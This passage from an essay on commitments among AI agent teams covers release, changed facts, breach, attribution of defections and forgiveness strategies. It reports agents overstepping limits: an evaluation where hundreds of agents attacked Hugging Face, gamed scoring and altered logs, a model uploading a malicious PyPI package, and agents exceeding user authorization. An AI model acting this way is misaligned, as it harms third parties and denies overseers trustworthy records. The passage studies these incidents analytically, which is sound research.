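The ledger nearly eliminated override in every model but Llama, but without the policy it made unauthorized release worse. When someone without standing to grant a release spoke, the models recorded one in 42% to 85% of runs and then acted on that false record. All five models were more accurate with the ledger and policy together than with the policy alone, although the difference is statistically clear only for GPT-6 Luna.

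The researchers scripted every message in these tests, and most of the runs used models with extended reasoning switched off. Reasoning made the smaller models more prone to the larger ones' error. Gemma's override rate fell from 53% to 9%, but its unauthorized releases rose. The creditors were people, and models may treat fellow agents differently. Still, a team's shared task list can easily have the same gap as the note that made Gemma worse. If the list shows only that A owes notice to B and C, a member reading it cannot tell whether B has waived its notice, or whether the waiver came from B or from somebody speaking for B.

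### Changed facts and the duty to tell the others

A joint commitment can become pointless without anyone releasing the members from it. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, imagine two drivers in convoy, one leading until the other knows the way home. Suppose each intends only to do his part for as long as the other does. A leader who realizes that he doesn't know the way can then speed off without a word, and a follower who recognizes the road can stop to admire the view. Even considerate drivers will misread each other. If the follower pulls over with engine trouble, the leader may conclude that the follower now knows the way and drive on.

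Levesque and colleagues therefore define joint commitment so that it outlasts private discoveries. The members stay committed until they mutually believe that they have achieved the goal, that it is impossible, or that their reason for pursuing it has gone. Mutual belief means that each believes it, believes that the others believe it, and so on. In the meantime, each member must be in one of three states with respect to the goal:

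- It is still pursuing the goal.
- It believes the goal achieved and is trying to make this known to everyone.
- It believes the goal impossible and is trying to make this known to everyone.

A member that privately discovers the goal is impossible must stop pursuing it, but then becomes committed to telling the others. *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) uses the convoy example again to argue that a team acts more like a single agent than a set of coordinated individuals does.

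Suppose A finds that its database cannot return records in the agreed format. A may stop trying, but it must tell B and C, who would otherwise keep writing code for a format that A cannot deliver. In the actual case, A found a faster format, but the agreed one was still possible and useful, so A's discovery met none of the three conditions.

Under this account, if B has heard nothing from A, it also may not quit merely because it suspects that A has quit. Continuing can waste effort, but Levesque and colleagues argue that B can reasonably do so because A is committed to telling it if the goal is hopeless. If every member left at the first doubt, the project would collapse, much as two prisoners who each play safe both end up worse off.

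Agents cannot reach mutual belief, however, when messages may fail to arrive, as Jennings (1993) notes in *The foundation of coordination in multi-agent systems*. In the coding experiments by Mediratta and colleagues, about a third of messages between agents went unread. A can instead ask B and C to confirm that they have read its message, and treat silence as a sign that they may not have.

Sending everything to everyone would bury the important messages. Jennings proposes that a team agree on a convention, a rule for when to reconsider a commitment and what to do next. One sample convention uses the same three triggers: the goal is met, unattainable, or no longer wanted. A member that meets its commitment informs everyone whose work is related. A member that drops a commitment because the goal is unattainable or no longer wanted always informs those who cannot finish without it. It informs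 those for whom it was merely helpful only if the communication channel has spare capacity. If A abandons the lookup function, it must tell C, whose screens cannot run without it, but it can wait to tell an agent that only planned to mention the function in the user guide.

Members also need a rule for how often to reconsider the plan. Jennings reports simulations by Kinny and Georgeff in which agents that never reconsidered their plans did better than cautious agents that reconsidered often. More sophisticated rules became more valuable when the environment changed quickly.

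A member can use changed facts as an excuse or get the facts wrong. Anyone, with or without standing, may report that a task has become impossible, but the debtor should check before dropping it. In the experiment by Wei and colleagues, a colleague made such a claim. Without the policy, four of the six models used the available tool to check it in at most 35% of runs, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 65%. The models also failed to pass on news. When Alice's delegate cancelled her request, GPT-6.1 Sol never told Alice of the cancellation without the policy, but told her in 88% of runs with it.

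### Leaving for a better option

None of these conditions allows a member to leave the plan because it has found something better to do. According to Jennings, Galliers proposed in 1988 that agents could drop a commitment when they found an alternative they rated more highly. But a promise that can be dropped for this reason gives the agent it was made to little to rely on.

*Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) describes contracts that let either party withdraw at any time by paying the other a penalty. The contract states each party's penalty. A higher penalty makes the commitment stronger, and a very high one makes it binding. A party that withdraws doesn't have to prove why. If the contract instead listed every event that would excuse withdrawal, the parties would have to foresee all of them, and one party might lie about an event only it could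 observe.

In Sandholm and Lesser's two-party model, contracts that let a party withdraw by paying a penalty can give both sides a higher expected payoff than binding contracts. They also make possible some deals that the parties would otherwise reject. This holds even though each party has a reason to delay withdrawing, in the hope that the other will withdraw first and pay the penalty.

For example, suppose A agrees to write a lookup function for B. Delivering it is worth 4 points to A. The function is worth 10 points to B, but adapting B's code to it takes 3 points of effort, so B expects a net gain of 7. They set the penalty for withdrawing at 7. C, which is not a party to the contract, puts 2 points of effort into screens that will be worth 5 once the function exists. After B and C have done this work, A receives an outside offer.

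| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A delivers the function | 4 | 7 | 3 | 14 |
| A takes an offer worth 12 and pays B 7 | 5 | 4 | −2 | 7 |
| A takes an offer worth 16 and pays B 10 | 6 | 7 | −2 | 11 |

If A's offer is worth 12 and the penalty for leaving is 7, A ends with 5 by leaving, one point more than by staying. B receives the 7 it expected as profit, but it has already spent 3 on code it can no longer use, so it ends with 4. A penalty of 10 would cover B's whole loss, and A would then keep its promise because leaving would give it only 2. If the offer is worth 16, A can give B the full 10 and still gain by leaving, and B is as well off as if A had delivered.

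Leaving C aside, economists of law call that last case an efficient breach. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, a party that breaks a contract normally owes the other party enough money to leave it as well off as if the contract had been performed. Defenders of efficient breach see no reason to hold a party to a contract if it can pay that much and still gain. Sandholm and Lesser point out that their contracts have a different purpose. The law usually assesses what a party owes after the breach, and penalty clauses usually exist to discourage one. Sandholm and Lesser's contracts fix the price of a breach beforehand so that the parties can take advantage of new opportunities.

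The main objection is that the penalty for leaving can omit what others have lost by relying on the promise. In the first withdrawal, it omitted the 3 points B had spent. In the second, it covered B's loss but not C's, and the three agents' total fell from 14 points to 11. The group would benefit from A leaving only if A's offer were worth more than 19 points, the sum of what A, B and C would give up. Sandholm and Lesser accept that the leaver's gain can be smaller than the other party's loss in a given case. They base their argument on what the two parties can expect when they sign, and they do not count third parties such as C.

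A team could raise the penalty for breaking a promise as others come to rely on it, and Sandholm and Lesser mention penalties that increase with time. But A would need to know who was relying on it and how heavily, which agents working in parallel often do not know. Full compensation also gives B no reason to limit how much it risks by relying on A.

Barbara Grosz and several colleagues studied the same choice in teams and called it intention reconciliation. In a simulation by Sullivan and colleagues, agents accepted over 90% of the outside offers when the researchers switched off the ranking that gave reliable agents better tasks.

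Because the team split the cost of each default, an agent usually gained by leaving. For example, an agent in a team of twelve might have a task worth 50, an outside offer worth 120, and no teammate free to replace it. Under the simulation's settings, its default cost the team about 309, including about 26 for the agent itself. The agent gained about 44 overall, while the other eleven lost about 283 between them. When every agent reasoned this way, the average agent's income was negative, even counting the outside offers. Once each agent was assigned at least ten tasks a week by rank, agents earned slightly more than they would have if nobody had ever defaulted.

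Das, Grosz and Pfeffer (2002), in *Learning and Decision-Making for Intention Reconciliation*, simplified the model enough to derive a rule. An agent that cares about its own income and estimates the effect of its choice on its reputation should default when

value of offer − value of task > βδ(1 − γ) / (1 − δ).

Here β is how strongly the agent's reputation affects its pay, δ is the weight the agent gives to the future, and γ is how much of its old reputation carries over to the next round. The threshold rises if reputation matters more or the agent cares more about the future, so it takes a larger gain to make the agent leave the plan. Every default also lowers the team's reputation in the market, and with it everyone's pay, but the formula omits this because the agent's estimate ignores its own effect on the team's reputation.

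When all members of a team required the same minimum gain to leave the plan, average income was highest at an intermediate minimum, so some defaulting was better than none. But mixed teams had free riders, because agents that left for a gain of 1 earned more than agents that held out for 4.5, whatever the mix. Both kinds earned more when the team had more of the reliable agents. Das and colleagues estimated that a default cost the group about 2 and suggested charging defaulters a fee of 2. They acknowledged that a fixed fee would limit agents that could find better solutions, particularly if conditions changed.

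A member that leaves and pays an agreed fee commits no breach, because the others knew it might leave and could decide how far to rely on it. A had no such agreement with B and C. Even if A had offered them a share of the time saved, it would have been setting the compensation for its own withdrawal after the fact.

### Harmful or unauthorized plans

Sometimes the members had no right to make the plan. A principled refusal is openly declining to carry out a plan because it is harmful or because nobody with the authority to approve it has done so.

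In July 2026, OpenAI was running a large group of AI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation, each in its own isolated environment. About 1,200 of them communicated through a message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned, and about 700 joined an attack lasting several days on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which none of them should have done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, describes how the agents coordinated. In a post of the same name, Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, explains that the agents found a way to cheat on the evaluation within four hours. They then spent days working together to get the scoring system to accept the cheating, and also tried to tamper with logs.

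An agent that had kept its commitments to this group would have made the attack more effective. At least one agent declined to take part because it judged another agent's activity to be malicious. Like the lazy raider in Bratman's example, it did not wrong its companions by staying out. The agents could release one another from promises they had made among themselves, but not from their duty to OpenAI to stay within the limits of the evaluation, and they could not consent to the attack on behalf of Hugging Face.

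A plan can be unauthorized without doing any visible damage. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user, Emily, who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent archives and deletes some itself. It removes only promotions she didn't want, but she had asked for suggestions. Zhang and colleagues built 286 tasks that an agent could finish either within its authority or beyond it. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. They did so about as often when it caused no direct harm (20.8%) as when it did (17.9%), and more reasoning effort made almost no difference overall.

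Agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that did not. More careful agents may be more likely to ask, so the difference does not prove that asking lowered the rate. The users in these tests were also always reachable and gave consistent answers. Even so, a member that doubts whether its team may do something usually loses little by asking the person in charge.

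A member may refuse only its own part in the harmful or unauthorized step. It may not replace the plan with one it prefers or secretly sabotage the rest of the work. If A thinks the agreed interface is slow, it can argue for changing the plan but may not refuse to follow it. The refuser should also say what it objects to, since otherwise a member could get out of any dull task by calling it harmful. Normally it tells its teammates. When the teammates are the problem, as they were in the July incident, warning them may only help them hide what they are doing, so the refuser should go to the people responsible for the system.

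### A test teammates can apply

B and C can judge a departure by whether the member had a valid ground before it departed and whether it disclosed that ground to the people who needed to know.

| Ground | What had to exist beforehand | Whom to tell, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Release | A cancellation by the creditor or someone else with standing | The creditor, before acting, if someone else gave the release |
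| Changed facts | Evidence that the goal was met, impossible or no longer wanted | Everyone relying on the commitment, as soon as the member finds out |
| Better option | An agreed right to withdraw, usually at a price | The other party, on withdrawing |
| Harmful or unauthorized plan | A specific objection to what the plan requires | Teammates or the people in charge, on refusing |

A's change to the interface fails on both questions. C had not waived its right to notice, the old format still worked, no agreement let a member withdraw by accepting a penalty, and the plan harmed nobody. A also told no one. The doubled speed is not among the grounds in the table, because B and C learned of it only after A had acted. If they now approve the change because it turned out well (ratification), they will be excusing a departure for which A had no ground at the time.

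An emergency could justify changing the interface without agreement. Suppose the lookup function begins corrupting records overnight, and B and C do not answer A's messages. A changes the interface to stop the damage and immediately posts what it changed, why, and how to reverse it. The agreed interface could no longer serve its purpose, A had evidence of this before it acted, and it told the others as early as it could.

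The two questions can also have different answers. Suppose B and C had each sent A a message waiving notice, and A changed the interface without reading either message. A broke no commitment, because B and C had already released it. But A did not know that, and if its log shows this, B and C have learned that A was willing to go ahead without their permission.

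## Telling a mistake from a betrayal

When B and C discover A's change, they see only that a lookup function returns records in a new form and that no message announced it. They would see the same thing whether A had forgotten the rule about giving notice, missed an error from its messaging tool, or decided not to tell them. This is the attribution problem, in which teammates see an action and have to infer the intention behind it.

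### Errors of execution and errors of perception

Random error, which game theorists call noise, can make teammates misjudge a member's intentions in two ways. In an error of execution, a member does something other than what it intended. For example, A writes a notice to C, but the messaging tool fails and C never receives it. In an error of perception, the member does what it intended, but a teammate sees something else. For example, A's notice arrives, but C never reads it and concludes that A didn't send one. In this second case, A hasn't deviated from the plan. Mediratta and colleagues found that agents often leave messages unread, so C should search its inbox before it accuses A.

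Errors of perception are harder to repair because they leave the two members with different records of what happened. After a failed tool call, A can find the error in its log and resend the notice, but if C overlooked the notice, A's log shows nothing wrong. If C then stops announcing its changes, A sees an unprovoked breach and may stop announcing its own.

### The chance that a defection was an accident

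Suppose B sees A defect and wants to know how likely it is that A meant to cooperate. Let p be the chance, before B sees anything, that A means to cooperate. Let e be the chance that an error turns an intended action into its opposite. B can then see a defection in two ways:

- A meant to cooperate and an error intervened, which has probability pe.
- A meant to defect and nothing went wrong, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − e).

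The chance that A meant to cooperate is the first as a share of both:

pe / (pe + (1 − p)(1 − e)).

If p = 0.95 and e = 0.05, then over 10,000 rounds A intends to cooperate in 9,500, and errors turn 475 of those into defections. A intends to defect in the other 500 and does so in 475. A defection is therefore as likely to be deliberate as accidental, even though A intends to cooperate 95% of the time.

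With a slightly better record of p = 0.98, the same count gives 490 accidents and 190 deliberate defections, which raises the chance that a defection was an accident to about 0.72. More reliable tools lower that chance. If p is 0.95 but errors occur only 1% of the time, it drops to 0.16.

B can also use evidence about this case. Suppose A's log contains an unread error from the messaging tool, and B judges such an error four times as likely after an accident as after a deliberate silence. B multiplies the odds by four, from 490:190 to 1,960:190, and the chance of an accident rises from 0.72 to about 0.91.

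The formula assumes that errors are equally likely in both directions. In practice, a broken messaging tool can lose a notice but won't send one that A decided to withhold. Correcting for this only moves the first result from 0.50 to 0.49. A bigger problem is that B may have little basis for estimating p, especially for a new teammate. The formula also separates only intended from unintended actions. Even if A acted deliberately, it may have made a unilateral change that it thought would help everyone.

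### Judging several rounds together

One defection is weak evidence, so B may prefer to look at several. Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, built an agent that does this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as A and B had earlier. The agent treats its partner's intention as hidden and each action as a noisy sign of that intention. It knows the error rate and learns from experience how likely the partner is to cooperate next. They compared it with an agent that takes every action at face value, and neither agent is a language model.

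They also derived a rule for how many defections to excuse. The agent looks at h rounds and compares two explanations: the partner meant to cooperate in all of them, or in none. If p is the chance that the partner means to cooperate in one round, pʰ is the chance that it meant to throughout. The agent should excuse at most

k* = ½ × (h + ln[pʰ / (1 − pʰ)] / ln[(1 − e) / e]), rounded down.

The limit starts at half the rounds. The second term raises it if the agent already expected steady cooperation and lowers it otherwise. With five rounds, 5% noise and the p of 0.954 that the agents had learned, the formula gives 2.7, so the agent excuses up to two defections. This is lenient, because a partner that deliberately defects once every five rounds will usually stay within the limit.

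Mahadew and Shock report that their agent did better than the face-value agent against tit-for-tat until noise reached 25%, where the two converged. But the advantage looks small. In the shorter runs they used to choose settings, the two agents' scores differed by at most 0.03 points a round at noise levels up to 20%.

### How two careful agents fail together

The intention-reading agent tries to work out what its partner meant. When two copies of it played each other, both cooperated in 80% of rounds at 5% noise, 60% at 10% and 25% at 15%. Cooperation between face-value agents fell gradually, and at 15% noise they did better than the intention-reading agents.

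At 15% noise, the intention-reading agents could still tell noise from hostility. A partner that always meant to cooperate would defect at most twice in five rounds 97.3% of the time, compared with 2.7% for a partner that always meant to defect. But the agents expected much less cooperation. The learned chance that a partner would mean to cooperate for five rounds in a row fell from 79% at 5% noise to about 26% at 15%.

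The decline starts when one agent sees a few accidental defections close together, decides that its partner has turned hostile, and defects on purpose. The partner correctly reads this as deliberate and retaliates. Both agents learn from these rounds that cooperation tends to break down, so each is less willing to excuse the next accident. Cooperation did not collapse against tit-for-tat because it has no beliefs to revise and cooperates again as soon as it sees its partner cooperate.

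The agents' starting expectations mattered most when noise was high. The table compares mutual cooperation in a separate set of runs with the maximum two agents could achieve if both always meant to cooperate.

| Noise | Highest possible | Neutral start | Start expecting reciprocity | Start expecting defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 79% | 87% | 89% |
| 10% | 81% | 62% | 80% | 71% |
| 15% | 72% | 26% | 71% | 14% |

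Agents that began by expecting reciprocity came close to the maximum at every level. Slower learning also helped. In the tuning runs at 10% noise, agents that revised their picture of the partner every 50 rounds cooperated 74% of the time, compared with 17% for agents that revised it every 5 rounds.

Copies of one language model may be prone to the same failure, since they probably start with similar expectations and would grow suspicious at about the same time. But the agents in this experiment could not ask each other what happened. If A can show B the failed tool call, the first accident need not lead to retaliation.

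### People facing noisy payoffs

People also cooperate less when they cannot tell what their partner did. In *Noisy Payoffs in an Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Evans and Sesmero (2022) had 80 people play matches that continued after each round with probability 0.9. Each player got 48 points if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 60 and the partner got 13. Players saw their own payoff but not their partner's action. For 36 of the players, the computer added a random amount between −24 and 24 to each payoff. If one of them cooperated and received 30, the partner might have cooperated and the computer lowered the payoff, or the partner might have defected and the computer raised it.

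Players cooperated 68% of the time without noise and 40% of the time with it. The two groups cooperated at similar rates in the first round, 57% and 61%, but their rates diverged as they gained experience. When a payoff was ambiguous, players misjudged their partner's action about a third of the time.

Noise made players less likely to return cooperation but barely changed how often they punished defection. By Evans and Sesmero's figures, players who believed their partner had cooperated returned the cooperation 91% of the time without noise but only 64% with it. Those who believed their partner had defected responded with defection 86% of the time without noise and 85% with it. Evans and Sesmero suggest that some players expected to get away with defecting, while others defected first for fear of being exploited. With noise, the most common strategy was to defect in every round.

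The result may depend on the kind of noise. Evans and Sesmero cite a 2019 experiment by Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette in which players received an unreliable signal of their partner's action and were told how reliable it was. Cooperation was not significantly lower than when players saw the action itself. Knowing the error rate may help players cooperate, although the two experiments differed in other ways and Evans and Sesmero ran only three sessions with noise.

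### What AI teammates can check

The players in these experiments had to guess from payoffs. A team of AI agents can often check a record of what each member did, which errors its tools returned, and what its context window contained at the time. Some systems also keep reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working out what to do. In A's case, B and C might find the following.

| Record | Suggests a slip | Suggests a deliberate breach |
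|---|---|---|
| Tool log | The notice failed to send and A did not read the error | A drafted a notice and deleted it |
| Context window | The rule about notice had dropped out | The rule was there when A made the change |
| Reasoning trace | A assumes that B and C already know | A considers telling C and decides not to |
| Later actions | A resends the notice when it finds the error | A finds the error and does nothing |

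Models are still unreliable at interpreting such records. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems. Experts marked the component and step responsible for each failure, and had to settle some disagreements by discussion. Given only the agents' outputs, a model identified the right component in 54% of runs and the right step in 17%. Given each agent's inputs and the system's setup as well, it reached 66% and 30%. B should therefore examine the information A had as well as what A did.

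The best current methods do somewhat better on short runs. The method in *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) works backwards from the final result through the handoffs between agents. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it found the right agent in 70% of 184 failed runs and the right step in 46%. On 1,140 longer runs, averaging 156 steps, two lighter models using the same method found the right agent about 52% of the time and the right step 22% to 24% of the time. Luo and colleagues also did not give these models the correct answer to the task, which made the job harder.

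These tests involve identifying who caused a failure and where, which is easier than determining whether the agent meant it. They also start from a known failure, whereas A's change passed every test.

Chen and colleagues let a model check a suspect step by rerunning the system from that point, which raised its accuracy at identifying the faulty step from 30% to 33%. To examine intent, a team could similarly restart A from just before the change, with the rule about notice restored to its context. If A then sends the notice in most reruns, forgetting becomes a more plausible explanation.

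Reasoning traces come closest to showing intent, but an agent may state a belief it had good reason to reject. In one incident, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository of Python software. The model repeatedly wrote in its trace that it was in a simulation. Anthropic found that the environment contained clear evidence that it was on the real internet, and described the model's behavior as reckless. Investigators may also be unable to tell what an agent believed. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 created an account on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and approached the maintainer of an open-source project as part of an attempted attack. The institute wrote in its technical paper, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison on his blog, that it was uncertain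 how far the model recognized that it was acting against real people. A teammate reading a trace should compare what the agent wrote with the evidence it had.

Records also need to be kept where the member can't alter them. METR found that agents in the July attack on Hugging Face had altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

### Why a member's own account counts for less

B can ask A what happened, but A has a reason to call the breach a slip whether or not it was one. Suppose 95% of members that slipped would say so, and 80% of members that breached deliberately would say the same. The claim is only about 1.2 times as likely after a slip as after a deliberate breach, so it raises B's estimate that A slipped from 0.72 to 0.75. The log entry moved that estimate to 0.91. A's account is stronger evidence if it points to something B can check, or if it comes with an apology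 that involves A giving something up.

An honest member may also misjudge its own failures. In *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 accounts of failures between two agents, leaving the cause deliberately unclear. They showed each account to each model twice, once as the agent that had failed and once as an outside reviewer, and asked whether the agent or its circumstances were to blame. In 23 to 31 of the 100 cases, depending on the model, it blamed circumstances when it was in the agent's role but blamed the agent when it was the reviewer. It did the opposite in 3 to 10 cases.

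These cases had no correct answer, so the experiment cannot show which role was more accurate. B may read A's log too harshly, and A may describe its own actions too leniently. A third agent could review the record without being told which member is asking.

Other evidence suggests that agents that seem to be excusing themselves are sometimes making an honest mistake. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) studied chains of agents working for different companies. In six-company chains, Claude agents correctly traced a fault to their own company 18.5% of the time and to another company 63.8% of the time. The gap disappeared once the researchers controlled for each agent's distance from the point where the fault entered. The agents nearest that point received material that was already faulty and blamed whoever had sent it.

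Agents may also be less self-serving than people. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) asked members of a pair to divide credit for good outcomes and blame for bad ones. Among people, the partner in the safer position claimed 47% of the credit but accepted only 30% of the blame. Agents in that position took nearly the same share of each. But agents chose the midpoint of the scale in 74% of trials, so some of this apparent fairness may come from a habit of giving middling answers.

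### What a wrong verdict costs

If B and C treat a slip as a betrayal, they lose a reliable partner and may provoke the retaliation they feared. Treating a betrayal as a slip teaches A that it can break the agreement and blame its tools. *Test-then-Punish* (2026) analyzes players who punish only after a statistical test indicates a deviation, and finds that either kind of error can undo the cooperation that the threat of punishment is meant to protect. Requiring stronger evidence reduces false accusations but lets more real breaches through. Generous tit-for-tat forgives a share of defections whatever their cause, so B and C don't have to judge each one, but raising that share still means punishing fewer slips and forgiving more betrayals.

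How sure B and C need to be that A's mistake was a slip depends on how much harm a wrong judgment would do in each direction. If F is the harm from wrongly accusing A and M is the harm from wrongly excusing it, excusing A has the lower expected harm when the probability of a slip exceeds M / (F + M). For example, if the team would lose two hours of work to a false accusation and six to a missed betrayal, the threshold is 0.75. B and C should therefore not excuse A while their estimate is 0.72, but they should once they find the unread tool error and their estimate rises to 0.91.

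If another unannounced change could destroy records that would take 60 hours to rebuild, the threshold rises to about 0.97, and the same log entry is no longer enough to meet it. B and C could instead back up the records before A's next change. They would then lose less if they were wrong about A, and they wouldn't have to decide what it intended.

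## Forgiveness when actions can go wrong by accident

B and C may never learn why A changed the interface, but they can decide beforehand how to respond to a defection, whatever its cause, and choose a response that does little harm if the defection was an accident. One such response is forgiveness, which means resuming cooperation without imposing the full penalty while still counting the deviation as a breach. If agents forgive too little, a single lost message can start a cycle of retaliation, but if they forgive too much, a partner can gain by defecting.

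### How one error traps two players

A player who follows tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. Two such players cooperate as long as nothing goes wrong. In the table, one of A's actions goes wrong in round 2.

| Round | A | B | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Both open by cooperating |
| 2 | Defects | Cooperates | A means to cooperate, but its action fails |
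| 3 | Cooperates | Defects | Each copies the other's move from round 2 |
| 4 | Defects | Cooperates | Each copies the other's move from round 3 |
| 5 | Cooperates | Defects | Each copies the other's move from round 4 |

The two now take turns exploiting each other, although neither meant to defect first. With the payoffs used earlier (5 for exploiting a cooperator, 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 0 for the exploited player), each averages 2.5 a round instead of 3. A second error can break the cycle, but it is as likely to lead to mutual defection as to mutual cooperation, and the players need another error to escape mutual defection. In 1985, Molander asked how much generosity a player needs when errors are possible.

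A short calculation gives the long-run damage. From here on, let p be the chance that a player cooperates after its partner cooperated, and q the chance that it cooperates after its partner defected, with errors included in both. Suppose both players have the same p and q, and each cooperates in a share x of rounds. A player then faces a partner that has just cooperated in a share x of rounds and one that has just defected in the rest, so

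x = px + q(1 − x), which gives x = q / (1 − p + q).

If 5% of actions turn into their opposite, tit-for-tat has p = 0.95 and q = 0.05, so x is 0.05 / 0.10, or 50%. More reliable tools don't change this figure. With an error rate of one in a thousand, x is still 50%, but the players take longer to get there. In the long run, the two players' moves in any one round are independent, so the four possible outcomes are equally common and each player averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1) / 4 = 2.25.

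Generous tit-for-tat copies the partner's cooperation but forgives a fixed share of defections, picked at random. If both players forgive one defection in three, a player means to cooperate a third of the time after a defection and succeeds in 95% of those cases. The rest of the time it means to defect, but cooperates by mistake in 5% of those cases. That makes q = 0.35, and x rises to 0.35 / 0.40, or 87.5%. The average payoff is about 2.86. Two players who always meant to cooperate would get 2.95, so this much forgiveness recovers most of the payoff that a tit-for-tat pair loses to errors.

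### When forgiveness makes defecting pay

Two players who always forgave would do better still, but each would then be an easy target. Suppose B forgives a share g of defections and A knows it. A defects once and then goes back to cooperating. It gains 2 at once, because it gets 5 instead of 3. In the next round B retaliates with probability 1 − g, and A gets 0 instead of 3. For a patient player, defecting pays if

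2 > 3(1 − g), that is, if g is more than 1/3.

A could also defect in every round. It would then average 5g + (1 − g), which beats 3 only if g is more than 1/2. The single defection becomes profitable at a lower g, so it sets the limit at 1/3. Nowak and Sigmund's 1992 bound on generosity is the smaller of these two limits.

*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) uses a simpler game, in which a player who cooperates loses c and its partner gains b. In this game, the limit on forgiveness is 1 − c/b. Cooperating makes the partner more likely to cooperate in return by p − q, where p is the partner's chance of cooperating after cooperation and q is its chance after defection. Forgiveness narrows this difference, and once (p − q)b is less than c, a player loses more by cooperating than it gains from the partner's response.

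In Wolfe and Plotkin's simulations, 2,500 players adjusted their strategies step by step towards higher payoffs, and at first nearly all forgiveness disappeared. If everyone learned at the same speed, the population ended in permanent defection. If learning speeds varied enough, cooperation survived and forgiveness rose back to just below the limit. So forgiveness can benefit selfish players, but perhaps only once most of them reward cooperation reliably.

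The limit of one in three assumes that players care about the next round as much as this one. If A weights the next round at 0.9, the limit drops to about 0.26. Errors can also let a partner gain by exploiting forgiveness. With 5% errors, a partner that alternates between defecting and cooperating against a player that forgives one defection in three averages 2.90, slightly more than the 2.86 it would get by playing the same generous strategy. If the player forgives one in four, alternating gets the partner 2.78, and playing the same strategy gets it 2.82. To be safe, a player should forgive somewhat less often than the limit allows, and it loses little by doing so.

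The limit on forgiveness also depends on how much time A saves by defecting and how much it loses when B retaliates. Suppose A saves 20 minutes by skipping a notice and loses an hour in a round without B's cooperation. B can then forgive up to two in three defections before A gains by skipping notices. If skipping a notice saves 50 minutes, B can forgive only one in six. If it saves more than an hour, A gains even when B always retaliates, so B needs a stronger response than withholding cooperation for one round.

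### Rules that repair particular errors

Random forgiveness does not depend on what the players know about an error. Contrite tit-for-tat uses some of that knowledge by having each player keep track of who is at fault. If a player's own cooperation fails by accident, it accepts the partner's retaliation and keeps cooperating. In the example above, B would defect once, in round 3, and both would cooperate from round 4. This works as long as A knows that its action failed, which for an AI agent may mean reading its tool's error messages. The strategy fails when an action is misread. If B wrongly believes that A defected, B retaliates and thinks it is justified, A sees an unprovoked defection, and neither considers itself at fault, so they take turns defecting as before.

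Win-stay, lose-shift repairs both kinds of error when the players move at the same time. A player using it repeats its last move if that move earned 5 or 3 and switches if it earned 1 or 0. If A defects by accident, A earns 5 and defects again, while B earns 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1, so both switch back to cooperation. The strategy is weak against a partner that always defects, because the player keeps switching back to cooperation. The defector then earns 5 and 1 in turn, an average of 3, the same as it would earn from mutual cooperation.

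A player who follows the Forgiver strategy defects once after a partner exploits it, then returns to cooperating even if the partner defects again. Whether this restores cooperation after an accidental defection depends on whether the players take turns or move at the same time. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues, 2013) studies players who take turns, and in that game two Forgivers return to cooperating within three rounds. If players A and B move at the same time and A defects by accident, B retaliates once, which provokes A to retaliate, and they keep alternating defections as two tit-for-tat players would.

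The table compares the rules using the same payoffs, with simultaneous moves and 5% of actions failing. The first two columns also cover misread actions and turn-taking where relevant. When the last column is higher than the one before it, an agent does better by always defecting.

| Rule | Repairs a failed action? | Repairs a misread action? | Cooperation between two copies | Payoff between two copies | Payoff to a partner that always defects |
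|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | No | No | 50% | 2.25 | 1.33 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, one in three | Eventually | Eventually | 88% | 2.86 | 2.45 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | Yes | No | 91% | 2.90 | 1.33 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Yes | Yes | 86% | 2.78 | 2.93 |
| Forgiver | If players take turns | If players take turns | 73% | 2.70 | 2.97 |

Contrite tit-for-tat does best here, since it repairs errors without being more lenient toward a deliberate defector. But in the calculation, it always knows when it has made a mistake and what its partner did. In a team that often misreads messages, generous tit-for-tat may be safer.

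The ranking changes when players take turns. Zagorsky and colleagues set the benefit of cooperation at three times its cost, with a 5% error rate and 100 rounds. Two Forgivers scored about 175 points each, compared with 105 for two tit-for-tat players and 107 for two win-stay, lose-shift players. A partner that always defected scored only 148 against a Forgiver. Only tit-for-tat players and those that nearly always cooperate could establish themselves among Forgivers, and neither destroyed cooperation. But when the benefit was only twice the cost, simulated populations more often settled on grim trigger, the rule of cooperating until the first defection and then defecting for good.

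Coding agents that commit changes one after another, each seeing the last, are close to taking turns, while those that work on separate copies and merge at the end are closer to moving at once. A rule that repairs errors in one arrangement can fail in the other.

Dal Bó and Pujals (2018) give a more general argument against never forgiving in *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation*. They proved that when players are very patient and mistakes very rare, no unforgiving strategy can hold its place in a population against every possible mix of newcomers up to some fixed size, but win-stay, lose-shift can. Even a rare mistake eventually happens, and unforgiving players then lose ground to players that make up with each other. The proof is less relevant to short projects, where the mistake may never happen and the players may not be patient.

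### How people respond to errors

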